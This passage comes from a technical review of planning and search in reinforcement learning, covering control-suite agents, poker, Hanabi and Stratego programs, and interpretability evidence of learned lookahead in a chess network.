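| Ant (Gym) | 4.8 | 11.5 | 137 | 539 | +166 | −1,901 |
| HalfCheetah (Gym) | 5.4 | 15.9 | 208 | 60 | −8,395 | +6,502 |
| Hopper (Gym) | 3.6 | 1.5 | 13 | 212 | −1,990 | −784 |
| Walker2d (Gym) | 2.5 | 3.3 | 37 | 44 | −5,870 | −1,963 |

The first six tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum score is 1,000. The other four come from Gym, an older collection where scores can exceed 10,000.

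The planner lowered MR.Q's score in 16 of the 17 tasks and raised TD-MPC2's in 12. On the humanoid standing task, MR.Q scored 868 without the planner and 111 with it. MR.Q had lower dynamics error than TD-MPC2 in 13 tasks and lower value error in 11, so model accuracy does not explain why the planner hurt MR.Q more often.

Without the planner, MR.Q outscored TD-MPC2 in nearly every task, so it had less to gain from search. If good estimates leave search little to correct, adding search should help MR.Q only slightly, but that doesn't explain such large losses.

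MR.Q's planner also chose the actions that generated its training data, so the networks with and without the planner learned from different experience. These changes in score therefore do not exactly measure the gain from search. Other researchers have measured it directly by switching off the planner in trained TD-MPC2 agents. In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026), this lowered the average score on the Control Suite from 820 to 560, but lowered the success rate on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, only from 84% to 82%. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports a drop from 67% to 38% on a smaller selection of Meta-World tasks, so the gain depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose.

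### Random search with exact values

Chang and colleagues use an invented problem to show that search can fail even when the model and the values are perfect. The agent has to move along a chain of states. In each state, one action leads to the next state and all the others lead to a permanent dead end. Only the last state gives a reward, so every state on the chain has a positive value and the dead end has a value of zero.

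Suppose there are A actions and the planner samples m random sequences of n actions. Only one of the Aⁿ possible sequences stays on the chain, so the probability that the planner finds it is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)^m

With 10 actions and 1,000 sampled sequences, the planner's chance of including the right sequence is 0.63 for three-step sequences and about 10⁻⁷ for ten-step sequences. If it misses the right sequence, all its candidates score zero and it can't rank them. An agent that compares the values of the ten available actions once always picks the right one.

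The failure comes from sampling whole sequences blindly. A search that checked the values after every action could drop dead ends immediately and look ten steps ahead with only 100 evaluations. Sampling from a good policy also helps. If the policy picks the right action 90% of the time, a ten-step sequence stays on the chain with probability 0.35, and at least one of 24 such sequences almost certainly does. If the policy is right only half the time, the chance that any of the 24 stays on the chain is about 2%.

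This helps explain why planners such as TD-MPC2's look only three steps ahead. A short plan also gives errors in the model less time to build up. But the planner added to MR.Q also looked only three steps ahead, so long sequences cannot explain why it lowered performance so much.

### How planning produces overestimates

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the harm to the combination of a planner that collects the data and value estimates that describe the policy. In its simplest form, training moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards

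r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy would take there. When the agent reaches s′, however, the planner may choose a different action. The agent may then have no experience of π(s′), and the estimate for it can be badly wrong.

Suppose the policy would swing a leg back, an action with a true value of 50 that the network estimates at 80. An agent that follows its policy swings the leg back, stumbles, and learns to lower the estimate. A planner may predict the stumble and swing the leg forward instead, for a true value of 60. Because it doesn't swing the leg back, the estimate of 80 stays uncorrected. Training also uses that estimate in the target for the previous action. With γ = 0.99, it adds about 79, although the planner will really obtain about 59 from that point.

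The error then also affects the planner. If the overrated state comes at the end of a three-step sequence, the planner uses the estimate of 80 and may choose that sequence over a better one. Once the agent reaches that state, the planner can predict the stumble and swings the leg forward again, so the agent visits the state without testing the action that the network overrates.

Choosing the highest of many scores makes this worse because it favours positive errors. If 512 sequences were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest score would be about 30 too high on average. The errors for real sequences are related, so the overestimate is smaller.

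*TD-M(PC)²* describes the same mismatch between policy and planner in TD-MPC2. The value network overestimated the value of TD-MPC2's policy by 15% for a hopping robot with four numbers per action, 231% for a trotting dog with 36, and 2,159% for a running humanoid with hands, which has 61. The data that lookahead produced allowed these errors to grow, although in theory lookahead makes an agent less sensitive to them. The same happened with the block-stacking agent that used search only to choose its actions.

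Chang and colleagues compared each agent's value estimates with the rewards it obtained. Adding the planner to MR.Q caused overestimation in almost every task. The planner improved MR.Q only in Ant, where overestimation was lowest. TD-MPC2 generally overestimated less, but its estimates were much too high in the five tasks where planning lowered its score.

These results show a limit to Alver and Precup's argument that a bad search affects only the current choice as long as the values learn from real experience. The planner's choices also determine which real experience the agent gets. MuZero reduces the mismatch by training its policy and values on the results of its searches. Running TD-MPC2's planner for every training target would be very slow, because each update would need 256 searches, one per example.

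### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

Chang and colleagues developed MRS.Q, a version of MR.Q that uses TD-MPC2's planner. It corrects for overestimation by taking the lowest estimate from ten value networks, both in the training targets and at the end of every planned sequence.

The networks' estimates tend to be close together for actions that are common in the data and far apart for unfamiliar ones. If the standard deviation is 1 for a familiar action and 20 for an unfamiliar one, the lowest of ten estimates is about 1.5 below the average for the first and 31 below for the second. The planner therefore chooses an unfamiliar action only if its average estimate is much higher. Taking the lower of two estimates, as MR.Q does in training, subtracts only about 0.6 standard deviations from the average.

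MRS.Q also adds no random noise to its actions, because planning already varies them, and it uses TD-MPC2's format for hidden states. Chang and colleagues tested it on more than 50 tasks with the same settings. In the Gym column, a score of 1 matches the performance of TD3, an older algorithm. The other columns show average reward divided by 1,000.

| Agent | Gym | Control Suite | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
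|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The strongest evidence that overestimation causes the harm comes from tests that kept the planner and changed the number of value networks. With two networks instead of ten, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 in Gym and by 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, but by only 0.04 on the Control Suite. Taking the lowest estimate in training but the average during planning also lowered the Gym score, by 0.33, so the correction matters during planning as well as training.

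TD-MPC2 has problems besides overestimation. When Chang and colleagues gave it the same correction, its average score in Gym rose only from 0.41 to 0.48. The increase was within the margin of error, and the new score was still far below MR.Q's score without planning.

How much MRS.Q gains from search is also unclear, because Chang and colleagues report no scores for it without the planner. Its large lead over MR.Q on the humanoid with hands could come partly from the additional value networks. But even the uncorrected planner raised MR.Q's score on these tasks from 0.31 to 0.38, so planning probably contributed. On the Control Suite, MR.Q without a planner did slightly better than MRS.Q.

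Training for one million steps on HalfCheetah took 10 hours for MR.Q, 16 hours for MR.Q with ten value networks, and 53 hours for MRS.Q. Planning therefore accounted for most of MRS.Q's extra training time.

### Training the policy to match the planner

Several other methods reduce the mismatch by making the policy behave more like the planner. TD-M(PC)² trains the policy to prefer actions with high values but penalises actions that the planner would have been unlikely to choose. BMPC trains the policy to imitate the planner directly, and periodically reruns the planner on old states to update the examples. BOOM also uses imitation but gives more weight to planner actions with high estimated values. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) treats search and policy training as a single process.

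Chang and colleagues object that a policy trained on the planner's choices has an unstable target. They compared actions every 1,000 training steps and found that the planner's choices changed much more than the policy's. In their tests, TD-M(PC)² still doubled TD-MPC2's score on the humanoid with hands, from 0.22 to 0.44, and BMPC had the highest Control Suite score of any agent, at 0.86. None of the three methods scored above 0.62 in Gym, where MR.Q scored 1.46.

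The policy and the value estimates can also be corrected together. PL-MPC, the agent introduced in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026), keeps the penalty from TD-M(PC)². It also learns from several real rewards at a time, gives more weight to actions from successful episodes, and lowers the value at the end of a plan when its value networks disagree. On a difficult balancing task, PL-MPC averaged 387, compared with 98 for TD-M(PC)², although results varied widely between training runs. On a difficult sitting task, it scored lower than TD-M(PC)², averaging 635 compared with 821.

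The better a policy imitates the planner, the less the planner should add to its performance. Spieler and Behnke tested this with BMPC on six tasks where the agent sees only images. BMPC's average score was about 504 with the planner and 487 without it, but the policy alone had the higher average in two of the six tasks. These results fit the argument for amortised policies, in which planning helps mainly during training.

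Some tasks still benefited from lookahead. On a task where a humanoid reaches for a target, BMPC's policy alone scored 2,117, and a different planner, Dream-MPC, raised this to 4,348. Dream-MPC takes five action sequences from the policy and uses the model to calculate how to adjust each one for a higher score. It makes 15 model predictions per decision, compared with TD-MPC2's 9,216. But on one button-pressing task, Dream-MPC lowered the success rate from 100% to 67%.

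Dream-MPC improved TD-MPC2's weaker policy much less. On the Control Suite, that policy scored 367 alone, 433 with Dream-MPC and 657 with TD-MPC2's own planner. A small search can therefore be enough with a better policy, when a weak policy would need a large one.

### Dreamer: planning only in training

Dreamer avoids the mismatch between policy and planner by using its model only in training. It trains its policy and value estimates on sequences of states and rewards that the model generates, then acts using the policy alone. According to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the second version can simulate 2,500 sequences in parallel on one graphics processor. Later versions, including DreamerV4, still train the policy on sequences generated by a model.

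Its predecessor, PlaNet, learned the same type of model but had no policy and planned every action. *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced Dreamer, reports that training took about 3 hours per million steps, compared with 11 hours for PlaNet. In the comparison by Spieler and Behnke, Dreamer also scored higher on all four tasks:

| Agent | Acrobot swing-up | Cheetah run | Hopper hop | Walker run |
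|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | 7 | 535 | 1 | 228 |
| Dreamer | 134 | 751 | 182 | 575 |
| Sampling planner with a policy | 12 | 674 | 43 | 638 |
| Dreamer with Dream-MPC | 147 | 836 | 298 | 632 |

The last two rows show that lookahead can help or harm this kind of agent. The sampling planner scored below Dreamer on three of the four tasks, while Dream-MPC scored above Dreamer on all four, although the results varied considerably between runs.

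*Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) treats TD-MPC2's higher scores as evidence that using a model when acting can beat using it only in training. Goh and colleagues give Control Suite scores of 820 for TD-MPC2 and 735 for DreamerV3. But the two agents differ in much more than planning, and MR.Q outscored TD-MPC2 on the same suite without any lookahead. TD-MPC2's policy alone scored only 560, well below DreamerV3. Switching off an agent's planner therefore shows how much that agent depends on it, but an agent trained to act without a planner may do much better.

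### Planning only in unfamiliar states

Goh and colleagues tested whether TD-MPC2 needs to plan at every step. They trained a small network to imitate the planner's actions. Their program, Fast-TD-MPC, measures how far the current hidden state is from those the small network usually visits. If the distance is below a threshold, the small network chooses the action. Otherwise, the planner does.

The table shows average Control Suite scores at one of the thresholds tested. The disturbed version adds noise to the observations and actions, pushes the robot and changes gravity.

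| Method | Normal score | Time per step, normal | Disturbed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner at every step | 820 | 27.3 ms | 616 |
| TD-MPC2's own policy | 560 | 1.9 ms | 390 |
| Small network | 623 | 1.6 ms | 405 |
| Planner at every fifth step | 743 | 6.6 ms | – |
| Planner in unfamiliar states | 785 | 6.5 ms | 586 |

TD-MPC2's policy lost 260 points without the planner, and imitating the planner after training recovered only 63 of them. Planning in 18% of steps brought the score to within 5% of the full planner's. When Goh and colleagues disturbed the robot, Fast-TD-MPC planned in 45% of steps and again came within 5%. Choosing when to plan worked better than planning at fixed intervals, and the two took about the same time.

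On MyoSuite, a set of tasks with simulated muscles, unfamiliarity was a poor signal of when to plan. At the same threshold, Fast-TD-MPC planned in 60% of steps and succeeded 37% of the time. Planning at every tenth step gave a 40% success rate, the same as planning at every step.

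## Poker, Hanabi and Stratego: search when information is hidden

In backgammon, Go and chess, both players see the whole position, so it has one value under best play. This holds even with dice, because both players know the odds of every roll. In poker, each player holds cards that the other can't see, and the value of a situation depends on what the players believe about those cards. Those beliefs depend on how each player would have acted with other cards. A network that rates only the visible situation therefore can't supply the values a search needs, however much it is trained.

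### Betting with an ace or a queen

An invented game shows the problem. Two players each put one chip into the pot. The second player holds a king, and both know it. The first player receives an ace or a queen with equal probability and keeps it secret. The first player can check or bet another chip. After a check, they compare cards and the higher one wins. After a bet, the second player can fold and lose one chip, or call by adding a chip, and then they compare cards.

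With an ace, the first player should always bet. With a queen, checking loses one chip for certain, but a bet might bluff the second player into folding. The value of the second player's options depends on how often the first player bluffs:

| Bets with a queen | Chance of an ace after a bet | Value of calling | Value of folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| one time in three | 0.75 | −1 | −1 |
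| always | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The second player sees the same thing in every row, a bet and a king. No single value is right for that situation.

The first player does best by bluffing one time in three, and the second player by calling two times in three. These strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The first player then wins a third of a chip per game on average. A first player who always bluffs, or never does, only breaks even on average against an opponent who adjusts.

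Ordinary lookahead can't find the bluffing rate of one in three. Under the equilibrium strategies, checking and betting with a queen are both worth −1, so an agent that compares these exact values has no reason to prefer one bluffing rate over another. In chess, by contrast, an agent with exact values could play optimally by always choosing the move with the highest value. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the same failure of lookahead in a variant of rock-paper-scissors.

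### Public belief states

When information is hidden, search can treat the players' beliefs as part of the position. A *public belief state* consists of what all players have seen and the probability of each private hand that each player might hold. If the players' strategies are known, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities. Suppose a player is equally likely to hold an ace or a queen, always bets with the ace, and bluffs with the queen one time in three, while the opponent is known to hold a king. After a bet, the public belief state contains the bet, a probability of 0.75 that the bettor holds the ace and 0.25 that they hold the queen, and a probability of 1 that the opponent holds the king. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that a value network for such a game must receive the beliefs as input.

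A move also has to be defined differently. Brown and colleagues imagine a game in which only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card that player holds. If each of two players has one of 52 cards and three possible actions, the state contains 104 probabilities and a single move consists of 156. Under these rules the players have no private information, and in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each public belief state has a unique value.

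The first player in the example can now use lookahead by comparing bluffing rates instead of single actions. Against the best reply, a bluffing rate of b is worth b chips if b is at most one third and (1 − b)/2 chips if b is higher, so the best rate is one third.

The second player can still be exploited. When the chance of an ace is exactly 0.75, calling and folding are equally good, so a search may settle on always folding. A first player who knew this would bluff every time. Brown and colleagues prove that a program can avoid this by stopping its equilibrium calculation at a random iteration and adopting the beliefs from that iteration. Individual choices may then favor one action too heavily, but on average they come close to an equilibrium.

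A stored policy avoids both problems. "Bet with an ace, bluff with a queen one time in three, call two times in three" is a complete solution that needs neither values nor search. Hidden information therefore weakens the case for greedy play on learned values much more than the case for a stored policy.

### Solving poker hands during play

No-limit Texas hold'em is too large to calculate an equilibrium directly. As Schmid explains, before programs used search, the leading ones solved a smaller version of the game and played from the result. This precomputed strategy, called a *blueprint*, treats similar hands and bet sizes as identical, which loses detail.

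DeepStack, which Schmid helped build, used search and learned values to become the first program to beat professionals at the two-player game. Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, followed its blueprint in the early betting rounds and then solved the rest of the hand in finer detail while the opponent waited. Brown recounts in *AI for Imperfect-Information Games* that Libratus defeated four top professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017.

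Solving every hand to its end takes a great deal of computation. Brown and Sandholm's 2019 six-player program, Pluribus, looked only a limited distance ahead. At each leaf, it let every player choose among several precomputed strategies for the rest of the hand, rather than assigning the leaf a single value. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, by Brown, Sandholm and Amos, had introduced this method for two players.

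The card game shows why it helps to give the opponent a choice of strategies. Suppose that after a bet the second player can choose only between always folding and always calling. The first player's average result is b against the first strategy and (1 − b)/2 against the second. The second player will choose the strategy that gives the first player the lower result, so the search again finds that b should be one third, which is the right bluffing rate, even though both strategies are poor. The method also lets search run on little computing power. The two-player program of Brown, Sandholm and Amos beat two earlier top programs on a four-core processor, and Pluribus beat elite professionals on 28 cores.

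Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues' program ReBeL learns the values of public belief states through self-play. At each decision in training, it builds a tree a few moves deep and calculates an approximate equilibrium over many iterations. Every iteration changes the strategies and therefore the beliefs at the leaves, so the value network has to evaluate the leaves again, whereas MCTS evaluates each new leaf once. The values at the root become training examples, and the program continues from one of the leaves. In a game without hidden information, ReBeL reduces to a method similar to AlphaZero's.

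In a simplified version of hold'em, a value network trained on randomly generated beliefs learned nothing useful, while one trained on self-play did well. As with MuZero, the estimates seem reliable only in the kinds of situations that arise in play.

ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) Libratus had beaten its four opponents by 147 thousandths, with a standard deviation of 39. Both programs used search, but these results don't show how much of their strength came from it.

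An earlier match gives a rough comparison. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) report that Claudico, a Carnegie Mellon program that relied mainly on its precomputed strategy, lost to four top professionals in 2015 by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, or 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Within two years, Libratus beat top professionals. But the two programs also had different blueprints, so the improvement cannot be attributed to search alone.

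### Brown's factor of 100,000

In a talk about his doctoral research, Brown described a plot of how a poker program improved as its model grew, with and without search. By extending the line for play without search, he estimated that a model without search would have to be about 100,000 times larger to match the benefit of search. He had spent the first three or four years of his doctorate making his models about 100 times larger.

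The Stanford slides label the plot "a medium-sized poker game" and credit it to 2017 work by Brown and Sandholm on solving parts of the game during play. The figure therefore comes from a reduced form of poker, and Brown reached it by extending a line beyond the models he had tested. Host notes for a podcast with Brown, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, give the ratio less precisely, as between 1,000 and 10,000.

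Extrapolating this far makes the result sensitive to the slope of the line. If play improves by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size, a factor of 100,000 means five such increases. The factor would be about 1.8 million if each increase helped 20% less, and about 15,000 if each helped 20% more.

The models were also tables of strategies for simplified poker, not neural networks. A larger table lets the program distinguish more hands and bets, but it does not generalise to new situations as a network can. The estimate is good evidence that adding search was a far more efficient way to improve on these tables than enlarging them. It does not show how much larger a neural network would have to be to match the benefit of search. Unlike Jones's measurements in Hex, it also compares search with model size instead of training compute.

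### Hanabi: one-step search and fine-tuning

Hanabi has hidden information but no bluffing, because all the players are on the same side. They try to play cards in order from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and learns about their own through a limited number of hints.

SPARTA, a search method from 2020, looks one action ahead. All players agree on a blueprint policy beforehand. The searching player samples hands that fit everything seen so far, assuming the partner has followed the blueprint. For each of about 20 possible actions, it plays out the game with the blueprint and averages the scores. It departs from the blueprint only if another action's average score is higher by a set margin. This is the rollout method that Tesauro and Galperin used in backgammon, with sampled hands in place of a known position.

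If both players search, each must work out what the other's search would have done with every hand the other might hold. There can be about 10 million possible histories, so SPARTA lets both players search only when the number is manageable.

This kind of search computes a separate result for each situation. Fickinger and colleagues replaced it by training the network further during the game. Before a move, their program simulates the next few moves from sampled hands and updates a copy of the network on the results, typically with thousands of training steps. It then compares the old and new networks on 10,000 simulated continuations and uses the new one for the next few moves if it is sufficiently better. Because similar situations share the network's parameters, what the program learns from one simulation carries over to others.

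When both players take part, the training uses only public information, so in principle each player could reproduce it, though in the experiments the program ran it once and shared the result. The training can find pairs of actions that help only together, such as an unusual hint and an unusual response to it. SPARTA would have to compare about 20²⁰ joint policies to look two moves ahead like this.

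Fickinger and colleagues tested both methods on the same two-player blueprint, in ordinary Hanabi and in a harder version with two hint tokens instead of eight:

| Method | Ordinary score | Perfect games | Two-hint score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 24.23 | 63.2% | 22.99 | 17.5% |
| SPARTA, one player searches | 24.57 | 73.9% | 23.60 | 25.9% |
| SPARTA, both search | 24.61 | 75.5% | 23.67 | 26.9% |
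| Fine-tuning, one player searches | 24.59 | 75.1% | 23.61 | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning, both search | 24.62 | 75.9% | 23.76 | 31.0% |

In ordinary Hanabi, one-step search by one player recovered 44% of the points the blueprint lost, and further search added at most 0.05 points. Fickinger and colleagues think this is because the blueprint was so strong that it left little room for improvement. In the two-hint version, which left more room, the joint search produced clearly more games with a perfect score than SPARTA did.

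The extra search takes a lot of computation. SPARTA with one searching player took 4 seconds per move, while fine-tuning that looked three moves ahead took 88 seconds. The joint version took 180 seconds and used more hardware.

Fickinger and colleagues also compared search, done by fine-tuning the policy during play, with ordinary training. They started with a weak Ms. Pacman policy that scored 1,880. With 800,000 additional simulated steps, fine-tuning raised the score to 5,510, while continued training raised it only to 1,920. But the program fine-tunes for the situations in the current game, so it needs new simulation for the next one.

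### Stratego: DeepNash and Ataraxos

Stratego has much more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible private hands, while Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. ReBeL's input includes a probability for every private possibility, so its method is infeasible for Stratego.

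DeepMind (2022) therefore trained its program DeepNash to play without search. DeepNash learned entirely from self-play, with a training method that steers the policy towards an equilibrium. Without such guidance, self-play in games like this can cycle, as each new strategy beats the last but loses to an older one. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the online platform Gravon and reached the top three in the platform's all-time rankings.

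Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that these results overstate DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy they could learn to exploit. DeepNash played at an expert level without search, but it was not superhuman. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players it met beat it.

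Their own program, Ataraxos, combines self-play with search. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* first presented it in November 2025. Against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. It also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while they estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Ataraxos also used about a thirtieth as many training games as DeepNash.

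Ataraxos does not list every possible arrangement of the opponent's pieces. A second network, which learned from the program's own games, generates plausible arrangements. For each possible move, the program plays 40 moves ahead from these arrangements with its ordinary policy on both sides, then averages the value estimates at the end. It combines the average q with the network's probability π for the move and the probability ρ from a nearly random policy:

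new probability ∝ (e^q · ρ^α · π^β)^(1/(α + β))

In Stratego, α is 0.002 and β is 0.02. Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the random policy gives them equal probability, and the search rates the second 0.02 higher. The second move's probability then rises to 0.63. The program now favors that move but still plays both regularly, which keeps it hard to predict.

Sokota and colleagues tested the contribution of each part of the search:

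| Version | Seconds per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| 200 rollouts, 10 moves deep | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| 1,000 rollouts, 40 moves deep | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| Same, guessing pieces as if the opponent played at random | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| Same, with β = 0 | 1.26 | 1,733 |

The search used against Niemeijer added 123 Elo points, which gives an expected score of 0.67 against the network alone. The much smaller search in the second row added 74. The gain is small compared with those measured in Go, although Sokota and colleagues warn that randomised play can compress Elo differences. They also point out that their search imitates a single training update, which limits how much it can add.

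Setting β to zero removed the network's probabilities from the formula, and the search made the program 362 points weaker than its network alone. A lead of 0.02 then gives a move a probability of more than 0.9999. The program therefore plays almost greedily against an imagined copy of itself and exploits quirks in that copy that other opponents don't have. An unsuitable planner could also ruin a good policy in robot control, but the main cause there was overestimated values.

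The test does not show that search explains Ataraxos's lead over DeepNash. DeepNash's code no longer runs, so the two programs have never played each other, and Ataraxos also had a better training method. If search also added 123 points against human opponents, the network alone would still have scored about 74% against Niemeijer, instead of the 85% it scored with search.

### Strong policies with and without search

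In Barrage Stratego, a shorter game with eight pieces per player, the network beat the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world without search. It scored 55%, 74% and 62% in 50-game series, counting draws as half a win. With search, it then scored 67% against the top-ranked player, Niemeijer. The improvement from 55% to 67% could be luck in series of this length, but Niemeijer had also had 50 games to learn the network's style before he faced the version with search.

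In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report another strong policy for a game with hidden information, the real-time strategy game Generals.io. They trained it for seven days on four graphics processors. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

The measured gain from search can depend on the opponent. Sokota and colleagues also applied their method to *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which one player faces a team of two. With search, the program beat its own network playing without search by 0.107 points per deal. Against PerfectDou, the best earlier program, search raised its margin by only 0.047 points, from 0.152 to 0.199.

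In Hanabi, they varied the number of players who used search:

| Players | Score, nobody searches | One searches | All search | Perfect games, nobody searches | All search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.45 | 24.61 | 24.65 | 69.6% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.78 | 24.86 | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.68 | 24.85 | 68.5% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.01 | 24.41 | 26.8% | 58.1% |

Search helped most in the five-player game, where the policy was weakest. The policy's weakness may not be the only reason, because the number of players also changes how much they have to coordinate.

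Without search, the newer policy scores 0.22 points higher in two-player Hanabi than the older blueprint of Fickinger and colleagues. When both players search, its lead is only about 0.03 points, roughly the margin of error. Search could therefore already provide most of the gain from better training, as expected from the argument for amortised policies. However, the two programs used different search methods, and their scores are so close to the maximum of 25 that a difference would be hard to detect.

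## Lookahead inside the network

In the cases so far, playing "without search" has meant that no program outside the network examined future moves. The network itself may still have done so, as a reader of Millidge's essay suggested. Researchers have tested this by examining the internal computations of networks that play chess and Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle from the MuZero experiments. In the networks for both games, they found information about future moves that affects the current move, but it is less clear whether the networks search.

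### What would count as evidence

When a network processes a position, each layer computes a set of numbers, its *activations*. If the network looks ahead, these should contain information about later moves. To check, researchers train a *probe*, a very simple model that predicts a future move from the activations. But a probe can also succeed by computing the future move itself from information about the present position. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on the activations of a network with random parameters, and see whether it does much worse.

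Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also alter the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reserve the word *search* for a process that generates several possible plans, evaluates them and selects the best. By these definitions, an agent can follow a plan without first comparing it with others.

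### Future moves in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 15-layer Leela transformer rated over 2,600 on Lichess without search. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called *attention heads* pass information between squares. The researchers could therefore look for signs of a future move in the activations of the square where the piece would land.

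Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that are hard to judge without lookahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a weaker Leela network could solve and those that the network under study got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

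Their main experiment used *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move, for example one with an added piece. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run and let the network finish. If this made the correct move much less likely, the network was relying on information at that square.

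In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, patching the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. In the example, h4 therefore strongly affects the choice of a knight move to g6, as expected if the network takes the later rook move into account.

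One attention head often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues cut this link by setting just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million such numbers to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When the researchers blocked the relevant piece's heads from passing on information about where that piece would stand after the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a random network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* later identified further heads involved in lookahead in the same network.

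These results cover difficult puzzles that the network solves, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. They traced one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects are weaker in the other 17%.

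### Winning moves that later layers override

The network can look ahead to a winning move and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a policy from the same network after each layer by leaving out what the later layers would add. They had these partial networks play one another and rated them on the scale of Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, where ratings are lower than on Lichess.

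| Layers used | 0 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1,082 | 1,356 | 1,670 | 2,268 |

The last layer adds 598 points, so its changes usually help. But Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the winning move and the complete network chose another, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same filtering criteria. About 87% of the puzzles the network failed involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them it played a quiet move instead.

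The network still showed signs of lookahead in these puzzles. Patching and cutting the link between squares had similar but somewhat smaller effects, and a probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network's value estimates were also higher for the winning move than for the chosen one in 97% of the puzzles. This may be one reason Leela solved more puzzles in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament when it chose moves by comparing values than when it followed its policy.

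Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. It solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before the change, but failed 129 that it had solved.

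Their figures imply that no layer had solved about 235 of those 519 puzzles. The shift therefore does more than recover moves the network had already found. It also makes the network more aggressive, which helps with puzzles because the answer is often a sacrifice. This aggression may also explain some of the 71.7%, but the result still supports the idea that a preference for safety contributes to the override.

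Search corrects most of these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. Part of the gain from search in chess therefore comes from recovering moves that the network had already favoured at an earlier layer. The researchers found that several Leela networks drop such moves in later layers, but they tested the cause in only one.

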